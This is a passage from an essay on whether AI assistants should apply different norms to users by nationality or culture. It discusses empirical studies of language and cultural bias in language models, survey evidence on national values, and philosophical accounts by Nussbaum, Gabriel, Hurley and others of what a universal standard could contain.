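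Changing the nationality doesn't reveal every objectionable rule. If Ana asked her questions while visiting Sarand, she might get the same censored answers as Dina, and the test would show no difference between them. The company should repeat the test, this time changing only the women's location. A different location is a good reason to give a different emergency number, but rarely a good reason to give a different account of whether a law is fair. If the company withholds the fuller answer because local law forbids it, the fourth step is to ask whether Dina could accept the law itself. She might accept a two-day ban on publishing opinion polls around an election, like the one in France. It is much harder to see why she should accept a permanent ban on discussing why her brother inherited twice as much as she did.

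## What measurements show about language, nationality and values

Researchers can test whether assistants already treat people differently because of where they come from, and whether someone's nationality is a good guide to their values. The evidence on the second question gives a reason to prefer person-centred standards even if the argument from arbitrariness fails.

### The same scenario in eight languages

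In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models on scenarios like one in which a government, after threats to critical infrastructure, starts detaining people without charge on the basis of confidential intelligence. Their test resembles the nationality swap, but they changed the language of the question instead of the user's stated nationality.

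They started from 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For each article, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write six scenarios in which a government limits that right, either mildly or severely, in ordinary times, civil unrest or a natural disaster. They then used Google Translate to translate the 144 English scenarios into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Zulu, for a total of 1,152. The models replied to each scenario with a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 scored from 1 (strongly rejects the government's action) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

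Scores were lowest in English and Spanish, slightly higher in Romanian, Zulu, Arabic and Russian, and clearly higher in Chinese and Hindi. GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time, ranged from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi. Samway and colleagues also wrote scenarios based on the European Convention on Human Rights and tested the models on them in four languages. The average score was 2.85 in English and 3.39 in Chinese, and each of the eleven models scored higher in Chinese than in English, so the pattern doesn't come from one unusual model.

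A high score isn't always a mistake, since some limits on movement after a hurricane are sensible. The difference between languages is harder to defend, because the government does the same thing in every version. The scenarios don't name a country, so a model could assume that a question in Hindi is about India, but even then it is hard to see why detention without charge would be more acceptable there.

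The translations are a more serious worry. In one English scenario, a hurricane leaves much of the country without power. The Chinese version that Samway and colleagues print uses a word for political authority, not electricity, and emergency measures may well seem more reasonable where authority has collapsed. They checked the translations by translating them back into English, but this would probably hide the mistake because the Chinese word also translates as "power".

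The scores are also rough. When two people rated 100 of the replies, they gave the same score to only 56. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.43. The two raters were within one point on 95 replies, though, so averages over many replies should be more reliable than single scores. Samway and colleagues queried the models between June and October 2025, and companies have since replaced those models. The gap in current assistants could be smaller or affect other languages.

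Four graduate students rated 20 of the English scenarios on the same scale, and their personal averages ranged from 2.10 to 3.60, a spread nearly three times the average gap between English and Chinese. But while we expect people to disagree about government powers, we don't expect one assistant to change its view with the language of the question.

Instructions had a much larger effect than language. When the models were told to defend government authority, the average score of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 2.27 to almost 5, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4. Anyone who deploys a model can write such an instruction, including a government ministry that runs its own version.

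These results concern language, which is only loosely connected to nationality. An Indian who writes in English would presumably get the English answers. According to Samway and colleagues, Rafiya Javed and others came closer in 2025 to testing whether models treat groups unequally, finding that models hedged at different rates when asked about rights protections for different demographic groups. That still tests what models say about groups, and a user's own nationality might have a different effect.

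Probably no company decided that its AI should defend rights less firmly in Hindi, but a company that knew of such a gap and left it would face the same complaint as one that neglected Makhuwa.

### Results that depend on the format of the test

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives evidence that measurements of a model's values can depend on question format, which is a reason to treat them with caution. The researchers put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, and reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes don't affect what a question means, but they often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries surveyed (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). A researcher might conclude from one layout that a model shares Japanese values, and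 from another that it shares Brazilian ones.

The same problem affects a claim by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Their test made the model choose whom to save and didn't let it answer that the lives were equal. When Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries in pairs, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others if it had no neutral option, but chose "No preference" in every comparison if it had one.

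This is reassuring, but it doesn't fully explain the ranking. Someone with no preference who was forced to pick would pick at random, and random picks would tend to even out across countries. GPT-4o's picks didn't even out, which suggests a slight bias that the neutral option hides. That bias could matter if an employer had a model rank job applicants without allowing ties.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether a prompt can make a model answer as people in a particular country do. With one published prompt, the models' answers were about six times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. With a prompt that software had optimized for the task, they were about twice as far. Someone who wanted to know what Japanese people think would have done better to look at the answers of people in other countries than to ask one of these models to answer as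 a Japanese person.

The language gaps in the human rights test hold up fairly well against this criticism, since they compare languages within one format and recur across models. But Samway and colleagues found that format mattered in their test too. None of the eleven models differed significantly from the four students when picking a number, but nine did when writing a paragraph. A government that buys a model "aligned" with its national culture should therefore ask how the seller measured this and whether the result holds when the question format changes.

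### How much of people's values their country explains

Surveys of people are a better source on national values than surveys of models. To find out how much nationality matters, researchers divide the variance in people's answers, a measure of how spread out they are, into differences between national averages and differences among people in the same country. If differences between national averages made up 100 percent of the variance, someone's nationality would be enough to predict their answer exactly.

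Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies of four kinds of values, including individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. Differences between countries accounted for only about 16 to 21 percent of the variance in these values. Occupation accounted for roughly half of the variance in attitudes to power. They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to a construction worker's a few blocks away.

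However, each of their data points is the average of a group, such as a class of students, so these percentages don't directly describe individuals, for whom the share of variation between countries is probably smaller. Taras and colleagues report that Geert Hofstede, whose surveys shaped this field, found that country accounted for 4.2 percent of the variance in people's answers. *A New Way to Look at the Data* reports that studies of values and personality have found 9 to 15 times as much variation within countries as between them, which would put the country's share at about 6 to 10 percent. Some of the variation within countries is noise, because people misread questions or would answer differently next week, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

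People in different countries also agree more about values than national stereotypes suggest. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analysed three large datasets, the biggest of which covered almost 85,000 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement about which values matter most. Values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence were important nearly everywhere. Only conformity values, such as obedience, seemed likely to be shared within a culture but not with outsiders. This exception matters because whether a grown daughter may leave home against her parents' wishes is partly a question of conformity.

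A newer dataset, Re3Culture, covers four Asian societies in more detail. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in questionnaires about their values. They also chose realistic situations, ranked the values at stake in each and wrote what they thought was the right response. On one questionnaire, the typical difference between groups within a culture, such as age groups or regions, was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. Chance may have inflated the first figure, because each culture had only about 150 to 200 participants to divide into groups.

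Yao and colleagues think cultural communities are a necessary middle level between one standard for all humanity and a separate one for each user. They found that even a small random sample of a community's own members represented that community better than another culture did.

### When a national average is the right measure

*On "Nationology"* (Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, 2021) argues that national culture is a real pattern. In the paper's view, culture is collective by definition, so looking for it in individual differences is a mistake. Averaging many people's answers cancels out the random variation and leaves the nation's central tendency. In *Nationology*, his summary of the work for the World Values Survey Association, Welzel (2021) reports that nations account for most of the variation in values when researchers compare towns and regions instead of individuals, and that ethnic,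 linguistic and religious groups account for almost no additional variation.

This is compatible with the low percentages for individuals. Suppose the variance among individuals is 100, with 10 between countries and 90 within them, and that people with different values are scattered randomly across each country's towns. If we replace the individuals with town averages, each from 100 people, the variance within countries falls from 90 to 0.9, because averaging 100 people divides random variance by 100. The variance between countries stays at 10, so countries now account for 10 out of 10.9, or 92 percent.

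The same survey can show both that nations differ in a stable way and that nationality is a weak guide to any one person's values. A broadcaster choosing a programme for a whole town can reasonably go by the average. But an assistant usually answers one person at a time, so the relevant measure is how well nationality predicts an individual's values.

### Why the average misjudges most people

A hypothetical survey in Norvia and Sarand, the two daughters' invented countries, illustrates what the individual figure means in practice. It asks 100 people in each country how much weight a grown daughter should give to her parents' wishes about where she lives, from 1 (none) to 5 (her parents should decide).

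| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norvians | 25 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 2.55 |
| Sarandis | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 3.45 |

The averages are almost a point apart and on opposite sides of the midpoint, so a newspaper could fairly report that Sarandis are more traditional. Country accounts for about 11 percent of the variance, which is close to estimates from real surveys.

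Suppose an assistant assumes that every Sarandi would answer 4, the most common answer in Sarand. It would be wrong about 70 of the 100 Sarandis, and badly wrong about the 25 who answered 1 or 2. Knowing people's nationality does help a little, raising the accuracy of the assistant's best guess across all 200 people from 22.5 percent to 30 percent.

The error is easy to overlook because guessing someone's country from their values is much easier than guessing their values from their country. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical model on people's answers to an international values survey. It identified which of five countries a person came from 89.4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. This accuracy does not show that nationality is an excellent guide to values.

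The invented survey shows why it doesn't. From one answer, an observer could tell Norvians from Sarandis 65 percent of the time. With 41 such questions and independent answers, an observer who chose the country that most answers pointed to would be right about 98 percent of the time, because each answer adds a little evidence. But the assistant starts with the country and has to guess the answer to each question, and each guess would still be wrong for 70 percent of Sarandis.

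### Training models on national values

Agarwal and colleagues did this analysis to check PLURAL, a dataset they built because language models tend to reflect Western values. PLURAL draws on a survey of more than 150,000 people in 92 countries. For 100 people in each of 20 countries, they had language models turn the survey answers into everyday dilemmas. They paired each dilemma with a response that fitted the person's answers and one that didn't, producing about 500,000 examples. They then trained separate versions of a small Llama model for Brazil, India, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

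The training reduced the model's error against each country's profile in a different study of values by between 15.7 percent (Japan) and 27.7 percent (India). Simply telling the model where the user came from made little difference. Agarwal and colleagues also had people in India, Japan and Brazil compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Indians and Japanese chose the trained model's answer over the untrained model's about 70 percent of the time, but the result in Brazil could have been chance.

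But the evaluators had to say which answer was more typical of values commonly held in their country, not which one they agreed with. A Sarandi who thinks a daughter should ignore her parents' wishes could correctly pick the deferential answer as typical and still find it useless as advice. So the test measures how well a model's answers match a country's common values, which doesn't show how well they serve the people there.

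Agarwal and colleagues warn that a model which defaults to the statistical centre of a user's country may stereotype the user. They also left the survey's values unchanged, so if a respondent thought men had more right to jobs than women, the dataset contains examples that defend this view. A woman asking for career advice could then get the opinion of compatriots who think the job should go to a man. On average, training hardly changed the models' attitudes to gender equality, possibly because the original model had already had safety training.

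National versions of a model may also differ from each other less than the real countries do. The five trained models kept only about 18 percent of the variation between the real country profiles. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, found a similar loss of variation in models without any special training. They asked 18 models to answer a values survey as a Brazilian, a Chinese, a Mexican, a Nigerian and a New Zealander. On a scale from 0 to 100, the most common answers in the real countries differed by 44.07 on average. The most varied model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 36.12, while GPT-5.4 reached only 25.06. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) likewise reports that models portray different countries similarly, near the middle of most scales.

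When models do reflect a culture, they may reflect some of its members better than others. Yao and colleagues found that simulated participants resembled people aged 18 to 44 more closely than older people. In Singapore, they resembled the Chinese, Indian and Malay communities more than smaller groups such as Eurasians. A Singaporean version of an assistant could therefore suit an older Eurasian woman badly, even if it suits the country fairly well.

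### Proxy error as a reason for person-centred norms

A proxy is a feature that stands in for the one that actually matters, as nationality does when an assistant uses it to guess what someone values. The evidence suggests an argument against this use of nationality:

1. A national norm for contested advice is meant to serve users by fitting their values.
2. On contested questions, nationality is a poor guide to a person's values.
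3. What the user says is usually a better guide, and asking costs little.
4. So an assistant will usually serve people better if it goes by what they say than by their nationality.

These steps don't depend on whether people choose their nationality. People choose to join a political party, yet party membership is probably better evidence of a person's values than nationality is. Miller could accept the argument too, because it implies nothing about what compatriots owe each other.

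The third step needs some care because, in Re3Culture, people's questionnaire answers barely predicted how they would rank the values at stake in a concrete situation. The questionnaires put pairs of values in the right order about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of this failure may come from the language model that Yao and colleagues used to match the two sets of answers. But priorities also changed with the topic. On average, participants ranked conformity above independence in questions about law and rights, but well below it in questions about their own life choices. So an assistant would probably do better to ask the daughter about her present situation than to rely on a stored profile of her values.

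The argument supports person-centred standards, but not giving everyone the same advice. In the invented survey, making one assumption about all 200 people would be wrong more often than making a separate assumption for each country. So if an assistant can't ask, a national default may be the best guess where little is at stake, as with the letter to the lawyer.

The argument also gets weaker as members of a group agree more. If 95 of 100 Sarandis gave the same answer, the national guess would be wrong about only five of them, and questioning everyone might not be worth the effort. But a group-specific norm fits people better than a shared one only where members agree with each other and disagree with outsiders. If 95 of 100 Norvians gave that answer too, one norm would suit both countries. This seems roughly true of the values that Fischer and Schwartz found to be important nearly everywhere.

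Conformity values are the most likely case. Even there, the few people the norm doesn't fit may have the most to lose, like the young man who has privately stopped believing. Surveys may also overstate agreement where people are afraid to disagree.

Akaliyski and colleagues could object that a cultural norm was never a prediction about individuals, so predicting them badly doesn't count against it. This is a good point about some questions. A Sarandi daughter who gives no weight to her parents' wishes still lives among people who do, and she may want to know how her relatives will react. The national average helps because it describes the people around her. Yao and colleagues asked participants separately what they valued and what they thought their community expected, and the two sets of answers were similar but not the same. An assistant can make the same distinction by telling the daughter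 what most Sarandis would expect of her without assuming that she agrees.

The argument from proxy error has no force against a norm that isn't meant to fit users' values. If a ministry wants the school assistant to make pupils more loyal, evidence that many of them don't feel loyal now gives it no reason to drop the norm. The ministry would still have to justify the norm to those pupils, and survey data can't provide that justification.

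## Where the content of a universal standard would come from

A company that stops varying its assistant's norms by nationality still has to decide what those norms should be. It could train the assistant to flatter everyone, to urge everyone to obey their parents, or to tell everyone the truth. All three assistants would pass a test that changed only the user's nationality. Step 5 centres the standard on persons, but that doesn't determine the norms either, because a company might sincerely believe that obedience is good for each of its users. To get from step 4 to step 5, the argument needs an account of what is good for people or what they are owed, and the accident of birth probably can't provide one.

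### Hurley's two islands

The philosopher Susan Hurley found a similar gap in luck egalitarianism. In *Justice, Luck and Knowledge* (2003), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, she argues that the aim of neutralizing luck can neither specify what egalitarians want nor justify wanting it.

Suppose two people are stranded on separate islands, and through luck alone one island is fertile and the other arid. One person harvests 100 sacks of grain a year and the other 20. An outsider who favours equality then fertilizes the arid island, and both people harvest 100. Neither of them had any more control over the fertilizer than over the soil, so the equal harvests are as much a matter of luck for them as the unequal ones were. The same would be true if the outsider had poisoned the fertile island until both harvested 20, or had improved the arid one only enough to produce 60,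 so we can't choose among these results by aiming to neutralize luck.

Luck egalitarians can reply that "neutralizing luck" is shorthand for removing differences in how well people do that are due to luck. Richard Arneson treats equality as the default and uses luck and choice to decide which departures from it are acceptable. G. A. Cohen says that extinguishing the influence of luck is no more an argument for egalitarianism than promoting utility is for utilitarianism, because each is too much a part of the view to justify it. These replies may well rescue luck egalitarianism from Hurley's objection, but luck egalitarians who make them concede that the case for equality has to rest on something other than luck.

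The argument from moral arbitrariness has the same limitation when people apply it to AI. It can support extending a standard to more people, but it can't show that the standard is right. Someone who already believes that an assistant owes its users sound medical advice can use the argument to object when a company excludes Nepalis. Caney's argument about the scope of rights similarly extends a right that people already accept. But someone who believed that assistants owe their users flattery could also use moral arbitrariness to demand that assistants flatter Nepalis.

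### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

*Creating Capabilities* (Nussbaum, 2011) gives one well-developed account of what people are owed, in the form of a list of capabilities. Nussbaum proposes judging a society by what each person in it is able to do and to be. A capability is a real opportunity, whether or not the person takes it. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a starving person and a fasting person both go without food, but only the fasting person could choose to eat.

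Nussbaum's list has ten items:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, which includes safety from assault
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, the ability to form a view of the good life and reflect on one's plans
- affiliation with other people
- concern for other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

A decent political order must bring every citizen above an ample threshold on all ten, and it can't make up for a shortfall in one by providing more of another.

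She wrote the list mainly for governments, so a company could reasonably ask why it should be responsible for anyone's play or emotions. But some items translate easily into norms for an assistant. The wife who asks how to get a court order against a violent husband needs the answer to protect her bodily integrity. The young man who asks in Yiddish about evolution is exercising thought and practical reason.

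Nussbaum also distinguishes the abilities people have developed from their opportunities to use them. Many societies educate people well enough to discuss politics and then punish them for doing it. A school's AI assistant could fail a pupil in the first respect by writing all her essays, so that she never learns to argue, or in the second by teaching her to argue but withholding the facts she needs.

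Because Nussbaum emphasizes opportunity, she thinks governments should make good health possible for adults without forcing them to live healthily. By the same reasoning, an assistant should tell a smoker the truth about smoking and help him quit if he asks, but it shouldn't lecture him about his health whenever he asks for a recipe. Nussbaum makes an exception for children, because they need some compulsory education to have these choices as adults.

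Nussbaum denies that human nature supplies the items on her list, because someone has to judge which abilities are worth protecting. People are born with a capacity for cruelty, but nobody thinks a child is deformed because her upbringing has stifled it. Other abilities are too trivial to protect, such as whistling "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head. To choose the items, Nussbaum starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity. She admits that this idea is vague, and argues for the items in detail. She defends play, for example, by pointing to women who do a paid job and then all the housework, which leaves them no time for play, friendship or politics.

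Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, identifies three methods Nussbaum uses to select the capabilities: interpreting how people actually understand themselves, looking for necessary features of human life, and seeking principles that people with different outlooks could all accept. None of these relies on the fact that people don't choose their birthplace. National origin appears only under affiliation, one of the ten capabilities, where Nussbaum includes it with race, sex, caste and other grounds on which nobody should face discrimination, so the idea of arbitrariness contributes to only part of that one capability.

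Nussbaum keeps the items on her list general so that each country can work out the details in light of its own history. She thinks, for instance, that a free speech rule that suits Germany might be too restrictive for the United States. An assistant could therefore follow somewhat different rules about political speech in the two countries while protecting the same capability in both. But such variation has limits, because capabilities belong first to individuals. A policy aimed at a group is justified only if it helps to produce capabilities for its members.

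### Gabriel's fair principles

Some reasonable people will reject Nussbaum's arguments, however good they are. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, starts from this problem in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that even someone who had discovered the true morality could not expect to persuade everyone by evidence and reasoning. Building that morality into a powerful technology would impose it on people who disagree, and could end in domination. He therefore looks for fair principles, meaning ones that people with different beliefs could accept for their own reasons.

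Human rights are one possible source of content for a universal standard. Some people accept them because they think human life is sacred, others because they see rights as a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights have a good record of preventing harm. Gabriel cites support for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. The content of the standard comes from this agreement, so it again depends little on the claim that nationality and culture are morally arbitrary.

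Gabriel acknowledges that rights against being harmed have wide support but often give no guidance, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also acknowledges that human rights apply mainly to how states treat individuals. The right not to be tortured implies that an assistant shouldn't help a torturer, but it doesn't help the assistant advise a daughter who wants to leave home.

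Agreement on principles can also be superficial. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what these words required. For example, two companies can both promise fairness when one means unbiased procedures and the other means sharing the profits. Few of the documents came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

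Gabriel has some sympathy for the idea that each society should use its own principles of justice, if those principles have the right kind of support among the people who live under them. But he denies that governing a territory gives someone the right to decide how AI is used there. He also thinks harmful or oppressive practices may call for limits on the technology even where most people approve of those practices.

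Gabriel's other method, which uses Rawls's veil of ignorance to choose principles for AI, gives the accident of birth a larger role. He thinks people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would want opportunities for human control and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of this last principle would require AI to benefit the world's worst-off people before it could count as aligned with human values.

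The veil stops people from favouring their own nation, but they couldn't choose a standard without some idea of what they might want. Gabriel assumes that they still know they are people with aspirations and lives to lead, and much of the standard's content comes from this assumption. If they cared above all about the honour of their families, they would probably choose different rules.

The veil settles some questions in the daughter's case more easily than others. Someone who might be either the daughter or one of her parents would reject a rule that hid her legal rights, since the daughter could lose her freedom and the parents would gain only some influence over her. It is harder to say whether this person would want the assistant to favour family duty or independence. They might prefer to let each user decide, but that already gives a lot of weight to individual choice.

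### Kazeev and Phan's floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should not train AI to match what most people value, because popular values are often bad. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month. In surveys in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, roughly nine in ten people said that getting a job through personal connections was common. Rich countries have similar problems. In Europe, 68 percent of people think bribes and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. An assistant that helped people follow local customs would help keep these practices going.

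One proposal is a minimum standard that every AI system should meet. It is modeled on constrained optimization, in which someone pursues an objective as far as possible within fixed limits. The objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, as judged by the results and not by whether the user liked the answer. The limits are accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. For example, an assistant may draft a persuasive sales pitch, but it may not invent a satisfied customer. It also may not overstate a treatment's benefits, even if this would make patients more likely to take it. The assistant declines when it can't give a useful answer within these limits.

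Above this floor, Kazeev and Phan want a good deal of variation. They think an assistant should adapt its language and manners, and make sensible guesses about things like which country's law governs a contract. It should also adapt to real disagreements about values, such as individualism versus collectivism, where no external benchmark shows one side is right. They call career guidance incompetent if it assumes individualist values in people who don't hold them.

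Kazeev and Phan do not argue from arbitrariness. They answer the charge that their floor is Western by saying that it matters whether people can check a value against something other than their own preferences, not which culture the value came from. People can check accuracy against reality, competence against results, honesty against what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness against how predictably rules apply. Kazeev and Phan grant that choosing targets of this kind is itself part of a tradition.

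The floor may rule out less than Kazeev and Phan suggest, though. They expect it to keep AI from endorsing caste segregation and domestic violence. It could plausibly exclude advice to beat children, since there is evidence that beating harms them. But suppose a husband in Sarand asks how to make his wife so dependent on his income that she can never leave, and nothing in Sarandi law forbids this. An assistant could give him advice that was accurate, honest, lawful and effective. Kazeev and Phan say that safety rules against lawful but harmful answers would remain. But treating his request as harmful means counting the wife's interests as well as the user's, and that premise isn't among the four parts of the floor. Nussbaum includes it, because she asks what each member of a family is able to do and doesn't treat the family as a single unit.

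### Laws that require silence or falsehood

Lawfulness, one of the four parts, also varies by country. Kazeev and Phan use the word mainly to mean the rule of law, under which predictable rules apply to everyone, including the state. An assistant respects this by refusing to fabricate evidence or arrange a bribe. They don't claim that every statute is just, and a cruel law can be predictable. They cite a UN report that 67 countries criminalize consensual sex between people of the same sex. If a man in one of these countries asks how to meet other gay men, helping him may break a law that a neighboring country doesn't have.

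Their most detailed answer concerns laws that interfere with honesty. Some laws require omissions, such as the European right to be forgotten, which makes search engines remove certain results about people. Kazeev and Phan expect companies to comply, since none will leave the European market over delisting. They recommend reading such laws as narrowly as possible and telling users when a legal requirement has affected an answer. OpenAI promises a similar notice in its localization policy. If the law also forbids the notice, the company should publish the kinds of restriction that apply in each jurisdiction. That is better than nothing, but a pupil who asks about a massacre is unlikely to read it.

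Other laws require the assistant to say something false. If the law allows silence, Kazeev and Phan would have the assistant decline to discuss the subject. If the law requires it to speak, no lawful answer complies with the floor, and the developer must either obey or leave the country. They observe that companies have done both. Only leaving complies with the floor, but it also deprives everyone there of the assistant's help with medicine and schoolwork. People who happen to live under such a government therefore get either a worse assistant or none.

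The three constraints also leave a gap, because an assistant that answers nothing is incompetent but never inaccurate, dishonest or unlawful. Under these constraints, the pupil has a claim not to be lied to but no claim to an answer. A threshold like Nussbaum's would give her a claim to an answer, at least if she can't learn the facts elsewhere.

Kazeev and Phan also concede that absolute integrity is unrealistic, because users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch. So they propose a standard "deliberately held above the one prevailing in the surrounding society", which developers would tighten as institutions allowed. If a company applied this country by country, people in the most corrupt countries could get the most pliable assistants. Here the accident of birth does give them grounds to object, because a standard already exists by which their assistants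 are worse.

### The case for many standards

In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that AI should help people flourish, in addition to being competent and honest and avoiding harm. They conclude that no central authority should write the more detailed universal standard that this goal might seem to require.

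Laukkonen and colleagues think safety rules can arguably still work under some central control, but that any central definition of the good life will become paternalistic or authoritarian. Their main reason is that people disagree about what a good life is. Aristotle thought it was virtuous activity, Confucian thinkers emphasize harmony and obligations to others, and Buddhists seek freedom from craving. What helps a person also changes with age and circumstances, much of the knowledge about this is local, and people often misjudge what will make them better off.

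They would therefore spread the authority. Communities and professional bodies could write their own norms for a shared underlying model, and anyone who disliked the result could leave with a copy and change it. For example, a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity.

Laukkonen and colleagues list values that recur in many cultures, including bodily and psychological safety, relationships, agency, and being able to make sense of one's life. They admit that some traditions rank these below stability or authority, so they would anchor AI to values that at least don't rule out liberty and pluralism. This isn't relativism, but they acknowledge that the choice reflects a cultural perspective, as any other would.

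Laukkonen and colleagues, like Kazeev and Phan, combine some fixed requirements with a lot of variation. The two groups disagree mostly about whom to worry about. Kazeev and Phan worry about what communities will do with the freedom to set norms, and the figures on violence against children suggest that they are right to. Laukkonen and colleagues worry about a few companies deciding how everyone should live, which also seems right, since no amount of accuracy or competence can determine whether someone should enter a monastery.

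Lack of choice matters more here than for the other proposals. Like the young man in Brooklyn, a child whose parents bought the homeschooling package never agreed to its norms, and a ten-year-old can't simply leave. That is a good reason to keep a floor under every package. But what the floor should contain depends on what a child needs, such as enough education to judge the community's beliefs when she is older, and not on her lack of choice.

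### The accident of the authors' birth

The people who write universal standards didn't choose their birthplaces either. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill observed that the causes that make someone a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. A policy writer in San Francisco who emphasizes personal choice might have emphasized family duty if she had grown up in Riyadh. It seems odd for her birthplace to decide how an assistant treats a user if the user's own birthplace shouldn't.

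Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, makes a related criticism from anthropology. She argues that AI developers treat one culture's assumptions as universal truths, including the assumption that persons are self-contained individuals. Many societies instead understand persons through their relationships, as in the African philosophy of Ubuntu, which ties rights and responsibilities to the community.

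Counting each person's interests doesn't require anyone to be an individualist, so a person-centred standard may survive this criticism. A woman may see herself chiefly as a mother and a daughter, and want advice on those terms. She can still go hungry while the rest of her family eats, and asking whether she has enough doesn't deny her relationships. A critic could answer that this is just what someone with a liberal upbringing would say, which may be true but doesn't show that the reply is wrong.

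In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), G. A. Cohen described an example from his own life. He had studied at Oxford and believed in a sharp distinction between statements that are true because of what words mean and statements that are true because of how the world is. Most of his contemporaries at Oxford believed in it too, while most of those who had studied at Harvard did not. Cohen had no reason to think that the Oxford students had heard better arguments. This disturbed him, though he kept the belief. His difficulty was that he couldn't say why his grounds were better than the other side's. Having a cause wasn't itself a flaw in his belief, since every belief has causes.

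Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), doubts that facts about a belief's origin usually add much to the problem. On this view, Cohen should be troubled because capable philosophers who know the same arguments disagree with him, whether or not he knows why they disagree. A belief can also have an accidental origin and an excellent justification. Many people first learned from their parents that slavery is wrong, and can now give good reasons for believing it.

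In *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), Katia Vavova argues that learning about an influence on a belief should reduce someone's confidence to the extent that it gives them good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question. Learning about such influences therefore can't easily undermine all of a person's moral beliefs at once. If she set them all aside, she would have no way left to judge whether her upbringing had misled her about morality.

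Suppose the policy writer has drafted two rules. Under one, the assistant encourages grown children to put their own plans first. She then learns that equally thoughtful colleagues from Riyadh, Lagos and Lima disagree about this, and that each finds the custom of their home town obvious. She therefore has good reason to be less confident, and perhaps to let users decide. Under the other, the assistant warns that a sleeping pill is dangerous with alcohol. She probably owes this belief to her schooling too, but her colleagues share it and anyone can check the evidence, so its origin gives her little reason to doubt it.

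Agreement among colleagues is only limited evidence, since they may all have attended the same few universities. Almost everyone can also be wrong. Nussbaum notes that for many centuries people did not see a woman's right to refuse sex with her husband as crucial. For similar reasons, Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present morality.

Mill's observation applies equally to local norms. If a Sarandi minister who wants the assistant to teach Sarandi values had grown up in Norvia, he would probably be defending Norvian ones. He can't avoid this problem by saying that he is only describing how Sarandis do things and not what is right elsewhere, because he wants the assistant to apply these values to Sarandis who reject them. The fact that the values are customary gives Dina no reason to accept inheriting half as much as her brother. He also can't avoid it by saying that every country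 should follow its own norms, because that is a rule for all countries, and whether someone believes it also depends partly on where they grew up.

The minister could instead give the supporters' reason for the inheritance law, that sons have to support their parents. Someone born in Norvia can assess that reason, for instance by finding out whether the sons actually do. The policy writer in San Francisco owes Dina the same kind of reason for her rules, and it isn't enough that everyone the writer knows finds them obvious.
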